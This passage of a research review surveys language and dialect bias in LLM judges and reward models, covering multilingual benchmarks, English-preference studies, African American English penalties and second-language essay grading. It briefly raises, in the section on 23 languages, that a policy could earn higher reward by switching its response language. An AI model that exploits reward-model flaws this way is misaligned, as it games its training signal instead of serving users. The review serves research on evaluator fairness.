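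The most informative part of MM-Eval uses reading comprehension tests that humans translated into 122 languages. The good response is an intact test, and the bad one mixes passages, questions and answers from different tests. The evaluator scores each one separately. In languages with less data, good responses scored lower and bad ones higher. Prometheus 2, an open judge model, gave one intact test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its stated reason was that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

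Son and colleagues summarise this in a single index. For each language, they take the gap between the average good score and the average bad score and divide it by the largest gap in any language. The index is the average of these ratios. With a gap of 4 points in English and 2 in Amharic, it would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Because the index uses only differences in scores, it doesn't change if a reward model scores every response in one language higher by the same amount. The commercial judges scored around 0.8 or above, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

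This pattern appears when an evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad ones and gives them all middling scores. It can look like a bias against Amharic if a researcher tests only good answers, or a bias towards Amharic if they test only bad ones.

### The judge's instructions

A judge model's scores also depend on its prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine prompting strategies on four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource, and collected 1.07 million scores on a 1-to-5 scale. Most of the texts were human-written references, which should score well in any language.

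The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt explained 1.2%. The combination of judge and prompt explained another 5.6%, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's scores by an average of 0.83 points, from an unusually low starting point. It lowered Aya Expanse's scores by an average of 0.32 points, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so part of the fall may be due to poor translation.

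Gemma's scores for African-language translations correlated most strongly with human ratings when its instructions were in the target language (0.46), while Aya's correlated most weakly under the same condition (0.22).

Some of the study's other comparisons are hard to interpret. For translation tasks, average scores varied by 1.60 points among low-resource languages and by only 0.13 among high-resource ones. But one dataset contained machine translations, whose quality did differ between languages. Without that dataset, language explained 3% of the variation in translation scores instead of 32.5%. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to give the most consistent scores across languages, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not use it for translation, where scores varied most. On summaries alone, its advantage was small.

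English texts also did not consistently score higher. Averaged over tasks, they scored between 0.13 points lower and 0.21 points higher than texts in low-resource languages, depending on the prompt.

### How researchers check their judges

Results vary so much by judge, task and language that researchers who use a judge model in Nepali, for example, would need to test it in Nepali. Many researchers do not test their judge in every language they use it for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language. According to the survey's paper-by-paper table, only 15 did so in every language they covered, and two checked the judge only in English.

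Eight papers had no such check, and two more tested only whether the judge agreed with itself. Three of the eight used judges on low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the judge for Nepali, citing earlier work on how well such models handle many languages. Another treated the judge's own choices as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Yoruba and Telugu.

The 33 papers also tended to use the same few models. GPT models served as judges in 26 of them and were the only judges in 10. Although 19 papers included at least one low-resource language, none included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

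The survey ends with four recommendations and a checklist for researchers and reviewers. The first is to validate the judge in each target language. The second is to have people rate at least a small sample, and to report who the raters were and how well they knew the language. One team in the survey validated its judge for medical advice in Romanian with only 100 expert-annotated examples.

The third is to keep older automatic metrics where reference answers exist. A measure of overlapping character sequences can show that a response is in the wrong language variety, which a judge might miss. The last is to test cultural knowledge separately from language ability. Watts and colleagues (2024), whose work on Indian languages is among the 33 papers, found that judges agreed less with people when an answer depended on local culture. They also found higher agreement when the judge compared two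 answers (κ = 0.49) than when it graded one (κ = 0.31), with the sharpest drops in Bengali and Odia.

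## Choosing between an English answer and one in another language

To find out whether an evaluator favours English, researchers have to give it answers in two languages to compare. Two studies did this with judge models and came to different conclusions. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that most judges favour English answers. Yin's *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found no such general preference. Its four judges usually called equivalent English and Chinese answers a tie, and when they chose one, it was more often the Chinese answer.

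### Right and wrong answers in 15 languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues built their test from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. For each question, they kept the correct option and one wrong option, and the judge had to pick between them. They dropped questions whose options were only formulas or numbers, which left 11,478 questions per language.

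The seven judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, the multilingual Aya Expanse 32B, and two models trained specifically to judge, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus. The prompt told them to ignore the answers' language and reply with only "1" or "2", so they could not declare a tie.

When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen3 did little better than chance. Accuracy was higher in Italian than in Chinese and Japanese, even though those two have more text on the web, so similarity to English may matter as well as the amount of data.

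The gaps between English and other languages were wider in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. Psychology, business and economics had the widest gaps, and mathematics and engineering had the narrowest. Zhou, Luo and colleagues attribute this to cultural and social content. Another possible explanation is that mathematical options contain more symbols and fewer words, so translation changes less of them.

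For the mixed comparisons, they used four arrangements. Here A is the judge's accuracy, E stands for English and O for the other language:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Other | A(E,E) |
| English | Other | English | A(E,O) |
| Other | English | Other | A(O,E) |
| Other | Other | English | A(O,O) |

Two formulas separate the influence of the question's language from that of the answer's:

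question effect = ½ [(A(E,E) − A(O,E)) + (A(E,O) − A(O,O))]

answer effect = ½ [(A(E,E) − A(E,O)) + (A(O,E) − A(O,O))]

The question effect is the accuracy a judge loses when the question is not in English. The answer effect is the accuracy it loses when the correct answer is the non-English one, and this measures language preference directly. Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 100 questions when the correct answer is in English, and on 75 of 100 when the correct answer is in Swahili. It picked the English answer 85 times in the first set and 25 times in the second, or 55% of the time overall. A judge with no preference would pick English 50% of the time, so an answer effect of 10 points means the judge picks English 5 points more often than it would with no preference.

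The answer effect was positive for most judges and languages. The question effect varied more. For French and Portuguese, it was negative with every judge, meaning that accuracy rose when the question was in those languages too.

The question's language affected some judges' preferences more than others'. With English questions, nearly all the judges leaned towards English answers. With questions in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always leaned towards English, M-Prometheus almost always leaned towards the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language.

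Part of the apparent preference for English is therefore a preference for answers in the language of the question. Suppose a judge favors English by 12 points when the question is in English and Swahili by 8 points when the question is in Swahili. On average, it favors English by only 2 points but the language of the question by 10. Most people want an answer in the language they asked in, so a judge that rewards matching isn't obviously wrong, although doing so goes against the instructions in this prompt.

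Reward models also seem to favor answers in the same language as the prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept prompts in their original language and translated the answers into others. They report that this lowered the scores, which they attribute to training data in which prompts and responses nearly always share a language.

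The size of the English preference is uncertain for two reasons. First, GPT-5.1 judged the mixed pairs in only one order for cost reasons, so a preference for the first or second position could affect its result. Second, the translations may contain errors. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports major defects in 38 of 144 MMMLU entries checked across six languages. In 23, the options no longer matched the originals.

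Such defects would make a judge look biased towards English. If the correct Hindi option is garbled, a fair judge may choose the wrong English one. If the wrong Hindi option is garbled, the correct English one is easier to spot. Both kinds of defect raise the answer effect. The sample is too small to estimate by how much, but a defect rate of about one in four is high enough to matter.

### Equivalent answers in English and Chinese

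Yin started from LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 instructions, each with two responses and a label for the one that follows the instruction better. In 319 items, the worse response is designed to mislead a judge. Yin told GPT-4.1 Mini to translate every item into Chinese and into a mixed form that keeps some English terms, and to preserve any mistakes. Four judges then compared the two responses in each version, in both orders, and could declare a tie.

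Yin then ran a separate test for language preference. The judges compared the better English response with its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. These are the results, in percent:

| | GPT-4.1 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, English | 77.9 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Accuracy, Chinese | 71.7 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
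| Flip rate, English to Chinese | 14.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Equivalent answers: tie | 95.6 | 82.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| Equivalent answers: English wins | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Equivalent answers: Chinese wins | 3.7 | 15.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

Every judge was most accurate in English. Flip rates ranged from 10.7% to 14.4% overall, and from 10.7% to 12.9% for the mixed form. Most flips changed whether the verdict was correct, and more of them made it wrong than right. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published rates imply that about 118 of the 838 comparisons (419 items in two orders) changed between right and wrong when the text moved from English to Chinese. About 85 went from right to wrong and 33 from wrong to right, leaving 52 fewer correct verdicts.

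Not all of this instability comes from language. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 12.1% of the English verdicts on average, about as many as translation into Chinese did, and 18.1% of the verdicts in the mixed form. Yin didn't run the same English comparison twice, so the share of flips that would have happened anyway is unknown. A few bad translations are unlikely to explain the flips, because the flip rates were still 9.1% to 13.8% after Yin removed 19 items that an automatic check had flagged.

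When the Chinese and English answers were equivalent, 92% of the 3,352 verdicts were ties. Of the rest, 208 favoured the Chinese answer and 60 the English one, but 126 of the 208 came from Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 Mini (31 Chinese wins to 6 English) clearly favoured Chinese. For Gemini (36 to 26) and DeepSeek (15 to 6), the difference could be chance.

The translation itself may explain some of the Chinese wins. GPT-4.1 Mini could have tidied the responses while translating them, and it then judged its own wording. Judges may also favour machine-translated text because it is predictable, as *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) proposes.

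### How both results can hold

A hypothetical judge shows how one model could produce both results. It can identify the correct answer to 80% of the MMMLU questions and has a very slight bias towards English. The bias is too weak to change its choice on those questions. On the other 20%, it rates both options about equally but must choose one, so the bias makes it choose English every time. It is then right on 100% of the questions when the correct answer is in English and on 80% when it isn't, an answer effect of 20 points. The same judge would call a tie every time if it compared Yin's equivalent answers and ties were allowed.

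If this explanation is roughly right, the preference for English should be strongest in the languages that judges handle worst, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues did find the largest unexplained language effects in languages such as Yoruba. Besides English, Yin's study covers only Chinese, which current models handle well. Running Yin's test without the tie option, and in Yoruba as well as Chinese, would show how much of the disagreement this explanation accounts for.

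The invented judge doesn't account for Claude Haiku's lean towards Chinese. The two studies used different judges, which may be the reason. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the pretraining mix decides which language a reward model favours. They describe a reward model based on Qwen3 as biased towards Chinese, and two others, based on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, as biased towards English.

Their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They measured consistency as e^(−k·|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the score of an answer in the prompt's language and the score of its translation. Because the measure uses the absolute difference, it cannot show which language scored higher. The Qwen3-based model was most consistent on Chinese prompts, which means only that changing the answer's language affected the score least for those prompts. The mix of languages in these models' training data is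 also not public.

The language of the judge's instructions may matter too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues wrote theirs in English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks on medical questions in which English answers to Spanish questions often got higher grades than Spanish answers when the grading criteria were in English. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. Some of the preference for English may therefore be a preference for answers in the same language as the instructions.

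### The same answer scored in 23 languages

A third study, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Four judges and four reward models scored responses one at a time, using the translated RewardBench items described earlier. The prompt, the response and the judges' instructions were all in the same language.

English scored close to the bottom. The judges' averages on a 1-to-5 scale ran from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models gave English the lowest average of all 23 languages. The less web text a language had, the higher its reward scores tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.81). GPT-4.1 Mini, which was also one of Yin's judges, gave English some of its lowest scores.

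This doesn't show that evaluators would choose a Hindi answer over an English one. The prompts changed language along with the responses, and a reward model's training doesn't determine any constant that depends only on the prompt. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy could earn higher rewards by switching language, but a policy can change only the language of its response. If Zhang, Chen and colleagues are right that a response scores lower when its language doesn't match the prompt's, switching could lower its reward.

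Every response was also one that the benchmark labels as worse. Son and colleagues had already found that bad answers score too high in languages with less data, because evaluators fail to detect their flaws. The new results fit that account fairly well. Skywork-Llama, one of the reward models, ranked 99% of the Chat pairs correctly in English but 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Scores were also more spread out in English than in any other language, as they would be if evaluators separated good and bad answers best in English.

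Scoring the better responses in the same way would help to settle the matter. If they also score higher in Hindi, the evaluators give higher scores in Hindi regardless of quality, but if they score lower, the evaluators are just less able to tell good responses from bad ones in Hindi. In either case, a fixed pass mark treats languages differently. Using the same pass mark for all languages, Skywork-Llama accepted 23% of the English responses in the Safety category and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

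### Do judges just prefer familiar text?

A simple explanation for a preference for English is that judges like text that resembles what they were trained on. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | preceding text)).

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed low perplexity as an explanation for a different bias, judges' tendency to favour their own writing. It found that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, regardless of who wrote it.

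Later evidence suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain even self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference on only the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On its measure, where 1 means no self-preference, the result was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for medical ones.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity explains judges' language bias. An exam option can have high perplexity merely because the model would have phrased it differently. They therefore had each judge answer the question in its own words, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the option in that phrasing, and calculated perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They measured preference as the log probability of the verdict "1" minus that of "2".

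Judges tended to prefer the more predictable answer. The correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). Even that may overstate the role of familiarity, because a model that can answer the question correctly will give the right answer both a lower perplexity and a higher rating.

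They then compared two regressions:

y = α₀ + α₁·Δppl

y = β₀ + β₁·Δppl + Σ γₙ·1(l = n)

Here y is the preference for the first answer, Δppl is the difference in log perplexity, and 1(l = n) equals one if the pair involves language n and zero otherwise. Each γₙ is the bias for or against language n when perplexity is equal. The language terms explained some of the preference that perplexity did not, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese, so familiarity does not account for all of the bias.

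This result depends on how well perplexity measures familiarity, and it may not do so reliably across languages. Perplexity is based on average surprisal per token, and tokenisers split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's average surprisal per token was almost the same in Hebrew as in English, although its total surprisal for the same content was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew. Some of the effect that the regression attributes to language could therefore come from unfamiliarity that perplexity missed. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that noise in their perplexity data could exaggerate the language effect.

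Zhou, Resck and colleagues ran similar regressions on reward scores, with total surprise in place of perplexity. They did this for four reward models in four categories. The table gives the share of variation in the scores that each regression explained, for one category per model:

| Reward model and category | Surprise alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2, Reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
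| URM-Llama, Safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma, Chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, Chat-Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

Across the 16 combinations, adding language as a predictor alongside surprise explained 1 to 19 percentage points more of the variation, with a median of 3. The increase was statistically significant in 15 combinations. So language usually explains a little more than surprise alone, but the two together leave most of the variation unexplained.

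The direction of the correlation is a bigger problem for the familiarity explanation. Languages that were more surprising to the underlying model tended to get higher scores, with correlations between +0.35 and +0.67 for the four reward models. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more leniently when they are uncertain. Within individual languages, however, the pattern depends on the reward model. In the Chat-Hard category, more surprising responses scored higher in all 23 languages with BTRM-Qwen2 and lower in all 23 with URM-Llama. Total surprise also grows with length, so these opposite results may partly reflect how each model treats long answers.

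## Judging African American English and other varieties of English

A difference in scores between languages can have several causes. A translation can garble an answer, a tokeniser can split text in one language into several times as many tokens as the same text in another, and a user who asked in English may want a reply in English. Comparing dialects of English avoids much of this problem. Both versions of a text share an alphabet and most of their words, so researchers can change the form while keeping the content nearly the same.

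Most of this research concerns African American English, a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For instance, speakers can leave out "is" and the possessive "'s", so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?". Researchers usually compare it with the variety called Standard American English or White Mainstream English ("mainstream English" from here on).

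*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) estimated how closely tweets in African American English match their mainstream English rewrites in content. It used a model to convert the texts to vectors and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. The tweets and their rewrites had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.53 to 0.87 between the mainstream versions and their translations into six other languages, and 0.41 between unrelated texts. Vectors can miss a changed detail, but the dialect pairs were clearly closer than the translations.

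### Seventeen reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 12 classifier reward models and five implicit ones. They removed items containing code from RewardBench and used rules to translate the remaining 1,843 into African American English. Ten rules change the grammar, and ten change spellings to match pronunciation. The rules apply to each item's prompt and both responses.

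All 17 reward models picked the better response less often in African American English than in mainstream English. The accuracy gap averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. One item is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. One of the reward models correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the reply "1234" in African American English.

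A reward model could make an error like this even if it understood the dialect, because the rules changed the refusal heavily and left "1234" unchanged. It would only have to give lower scores to the altered wording. Another reward model, given the problem of dividing 45 by 9, preferred "22.5" to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, the wrong response is only a few words long. Those eight are illustrations, so the share of such cases among all the errors is unknown, but they show how a directional preference can produce an accuracy gap.

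The researchers also measured directional preference by comparing the scores of the two versions of a text. The table shows how many reward models favoured each variety. The last column gives the strength of the preference as Cohen's d, the average score difference in standard deviations. Positive values indicate a preference for mainstream English.

| | Favour mainstream | Favour African American | No clear preference | Range of d |
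|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated benchmark | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replies to a mainstream prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Replies to an African American English prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

In the last two rows, the prompt stays the same and only the reply changes, so an offset that depends on the prompt cannot affect the result. Every reward model scored the mainstream replies higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. Averaged over the 17 models, d was 0.62 for mainstream prompts and 0.57 for African American English ones. Matching the user's variety therefore made almost no difference, whereas matching the user's language often matters a good deal, as the exam questions in 15 languages showed. Training on these scores would reward a policy for answering everyone in mainstream English.

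Some speakers of African American English may prefer a chatbot that replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American English as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. But the reward models could have learned little about such preferences from their training data. A dialect classifier assigned the public preference data behind 13 of the models an average probability of only 0.05 to 0.08 of being African American English, compared with 0.39 for the human-written texts.

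Those human-written texts are the exception in the table, because more reward models favoured the African American English version than favoured the mainstream one. They comprise 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American English with mainstream versions that people wrote. The three strongest preferences for African American English all came from implicit reward models, whose scores depend heavily on exact wording. The researchers also correlated scores with how strongly the classifier associated each text with African American English, and nine of the 17 models tended to score texts lower when that association was stronger. This comparison is less controlled because the tweets also differ in content.

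Mire and colleagues put more weight on the translated benchmark, because the tweets have no prompts and don't much resemble the replies that reward models normally score. But the translations also have problems. In an earlier check, linguistics students who speak African American English gave the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. In the printed examples, "manage" becomes "manned" and "euthanize" becomes "ufenize". The classifier's probability of African American English for the better responses rose only from 0.06 to 0.10 after translation. Part of the penalty may therefore be for spellings that no speaker would use.

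### From tokeniser to gradient

Yang investigated the cause of dialect gaps in general language models, which serve as base models for evaluators. The tokeniser seems to be a minor cause. Seven tokenisers used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for African American English than for mainstream English, a much smaller increase than for Hindi or Khmer.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how familiar a dialect is to a model. When a rule-based system converted texts into five varieties, Appalachian, Chicano and African American English needed more tokens than mainstream English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yet the models predicted those last two least well, with perplexity per token about four and five times that of mainstream English, compared with about three times for African American English.

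A later set of 1,200 reasoning problems covers algorithms, logic, maths and planning, with each problem written in both mainstream and African American English. All eight language models that Yang tested solved fewer of the problems in African American English, with accuracy 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower. When reasoning step by step, GPT-5.5, the stronger of the two OpenAI models tested, solved 91.1% of the problems in mainstream English and 88.0% in African American English.

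To test whether the tokeniser causes this gap, Yang fed the problems to nine smaller models one character at a time, which removes the word pieces that might favour mainstream English. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could still identify the variety of English from a model's hidden state with at least 86% accuracy.

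This is good evidence that the gap does not depend on how the tokeniser splits a problem when the model answers it. Tokenisation could still have contributed during training, though, because the models learned from text split in the usual way.

The remaining tests concern pretraining. All nine base models tested predicted the African American English problems less well. Their loss per token was 0.56 higher on average, which makes the perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

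Yang then computed a gradient for each problem: the direction in which training on that text would move the model's weights. Full gradients have billions of entries, so a random projection compressed each one to 8,192 numbers. If a model learned mainly from the content, the two versions of one problem should give similar gradients. These were the average cosine similarities:

| Pair of texts | Similarity of gradients |
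|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems in mainstream English | 0.57 |
| A mainstream problem and a copy with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| A mainstream problem and a copy missing 15% of its characters | 0.36 |
| A mainstream problem and its African American English version | 0.35 |

Measured by gradient similarity, changing a problem's dialect alters what a model would learn more than changing the problem itself does. Yang interprets this to mean that dialect text is harder to learn from. But some of the difference may be harmless, because next-token training teaches wording as well as content, and a model should learn something different from "ain't" than from "isn't". Gradient similarity also had almost no correlation (−0.013) with whether a model solved both versions of a problem.

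In Yang's experiments, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translations of the same problems lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. That difference seems too large to be explained by general sensitivity to unusual text. Because Yang trained no models, the experiments cannot show when in training the gap arises.

### One answer, two versions of the question

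A base model that handles a dialect less well could pass the weakness on to a reward model, much as it can pass on a preference for "Freedom" over "Love". Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once after the mainstream version of the question and once after the African American English version:

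Δr = r(mainstream question, answer) − r(African American English question, answer).

Δr is the difference between the scores a reward model gives an answer after the mainstream English question and after the African American English one. If only the answer's content affected the score, Δr would average zero. The average differed significantly from zero for eight reward models. Five of them scored the answer higher after the mainstream question, and three scored it higher after the African American English one.

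The direction of the difference also depended on the subject, and it reversed at least once for every reward model. Averaged over all ten models, scores were 0.43 higher after the mainstream English question for algorithms, but higher after the African American English question for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). In maths, scores were 0.04 higher after the mainstream English question, which was not a significant difference. All of these effects were small, with d no larger than 0.25.

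One comparison suggests that instruction tuning can reverse the average preference. A reward model that the research institute Ai2 built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged +0.41, while one it built on the instruction-tuned version averaged −0.19, a preference for African American English. The two reward models were trained separately, so this is not a before-and-after measurement of one model. Instruction tuning does not always lead to a preference for African American English, since Ai2's reward model based on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B averaged +0.03.

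A more basic problem with all of these figures is that the two versions of a question are different prompts. Preference training can leave the offset between prompts undetermined, and a gap of 0.41 may be such an offset. These offsets need not point the same way in logic as in algorithms. A policy could not exploit them, since it does not choose the question, but under a fixed pass mark equally good answers could pass or fail depending on the user's dialect.

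Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a variant of the question about the greatest thing ever that Christian and colleagues had used. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than tokens that appeared only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The question is the same for every token, so there is no offset, but the tokens differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is an unlikely answer in any dialect. The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models favor African American English, though it does count against the idea that they give every dialect word a lower score.

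### Steady or unstable?

The two studies varied different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between their results. Mire and colleagues changed the reply and found a penalty in all 17 reward models. Yang found preferences that changed direction, but did so by changing the question and keeping the answer fixed. A single reward model's scores could shift arbitrarily from one question to another while the model still preferred replies in mainstream English. Yang's tests include no dialect reply longer than a word, so they do not contradict the main result of *Rejected Dialects*.

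The two studies also use different material. RewardBench has many chat and safety items with replies of a paragraph or more, where tone and wording can reasonably affect a score, while the reasoning problems have definite answers. No reward model appears in both studies, and Yang's are mostly newer, so better training could also explain some of the difference in results.

*Rejected Dialects* itself provides the strongest reason to doubt a consistent penalty. When people wrote the texts, the direction of the preference varied across reward models. Tweets without prompts may be too unusual an input for the scores to mean much, or the consistent penalty may be partly a response to spellings generated by rules.

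Two experiments could separate these explanations. In one, speakers would write replies to ordinary prompts in both varieties, as Mire and colleagues recommend. In the other, researchers would score mainstream replies with an equal number of random spelling errors. Yang used such errors as a control for gradients and accuracy, but not for reward scores. A preference for mainstream replies is well established for rule-translated text but still unsettled for text that people wrote.

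### Judge models

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models judge how toxic statements were, both in standard English and after conversion into ten dialects using rules. All three models were most accurate on standard English, but their accuracy on the dialects was only 2.2 to 3.9 points lower on average. Disagreement with people was a far bigger problem, as the models matched human ratings only about half the time across all 60 language varieties in the study.

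Ratings of the writer show a more consistent pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compares how 19 models rated texts in African American English and in mainstream English. Eighteen models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, 16 rated them as less intelligent, and 14 rated the texts as less credible. Many of the individual differences were small, and only 121 of the 304 combinations of model and question were statistically significant. But the agreement in direction across so many models is hard to attribute to chance.

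These ratings do not translate directly into lower scores for answers, because an evaluator that scores helpfulness is not asked how intelligent the writer is. Credibility ratings are more relevant, since a judge that rates a text as less credible could easily rate it as less accurate too. The test format may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger bias when a model sees both versions at once, as many judges do.

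### Second-language writers

Schools and testing companies use language models to grade essays, and many of the writers learned English as a second language. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways. One version imitated non-native phrasing, as in "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

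The instructions did not work for essays. These are the average numbers of points lost there:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in maths. A grader can check whether x equals 4 however the student phrases it, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording. This difficulty also affects the experiment itself, because Jadhav and colleagues wrote the 20 essays and their variants themselves, and a casual rewrite may lose some precision as well as formality.

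Using real essays avoids invented phrasing, but the essays being compared no longer have the same content. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B as a grader and ran it on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university admission. The writers had 11 first languages, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored essays by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, on a scale up to 5. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

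Gayed offers two explanations. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that should not count, or the bands may be too coarse. Each band covers several scores, and if German speakers write better English on average, their essays will tend to be near the top of each band.

The published figures fit the second explanation closely. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Ranking all 11 groups by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands (a rank correlation of about 0.96). Coarse bands would produce this pattern, but so would a grader that had learned which groups usually do well and adjusted its scores accordingly. Distinguishing the two would require the raters' original scores, which the public data leaves out.

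Some evidence suggests that an LLM grader's errors are related to whether an essay seems to be by a non-native speaker. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score essays by American school students and, in a separate session, guess whether each writer was a native speaker. Its scores for non-native writers were further from the human scores when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

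This does not show that recognising the writers as non-native caused the errors. The essays that GPT-4o identified as non-native probably had more unusual English, which could make them harder to score for other reasons. GPT-4o's guesses were also right only about 82% of the time, while guessing "native" for every essay would have been right about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias between first-language groups.

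A similar penalty occurs outside English. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated emails by second-language writers of Japanese lower for competence and warmth, without being told who wrote them. Human raters showed much the same pattern, marking the writers down most for fluency and least for solidarity. Checking a judge against human ratings will not reveal a bias like this that people and models share.

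## What annotators prefer and how it enters the labels

Biases that people and models share can reach a reward model through its preference labels. How much bias the labels carry depends partly on which annotators developers hire and the instructions they give.

### Annotators and their instructions

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and counted agreement below 75% against an applicant. The researchers also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts. Once hired, annotators could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and this process suits that aim. Although contractors produced the labels, they partly reflect the tastes of a few researchers.

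According to Coyne, Anthropic let crowdworkers in a 2022 project decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, and did not filter them by agreement. This avoids copying the researchers' tastes, but people who write sophisticated prose may also reward it. In the same year, DeepMind asked annotators about specific rules, such as whether a response offered financial advice, which leaves less room for taste.

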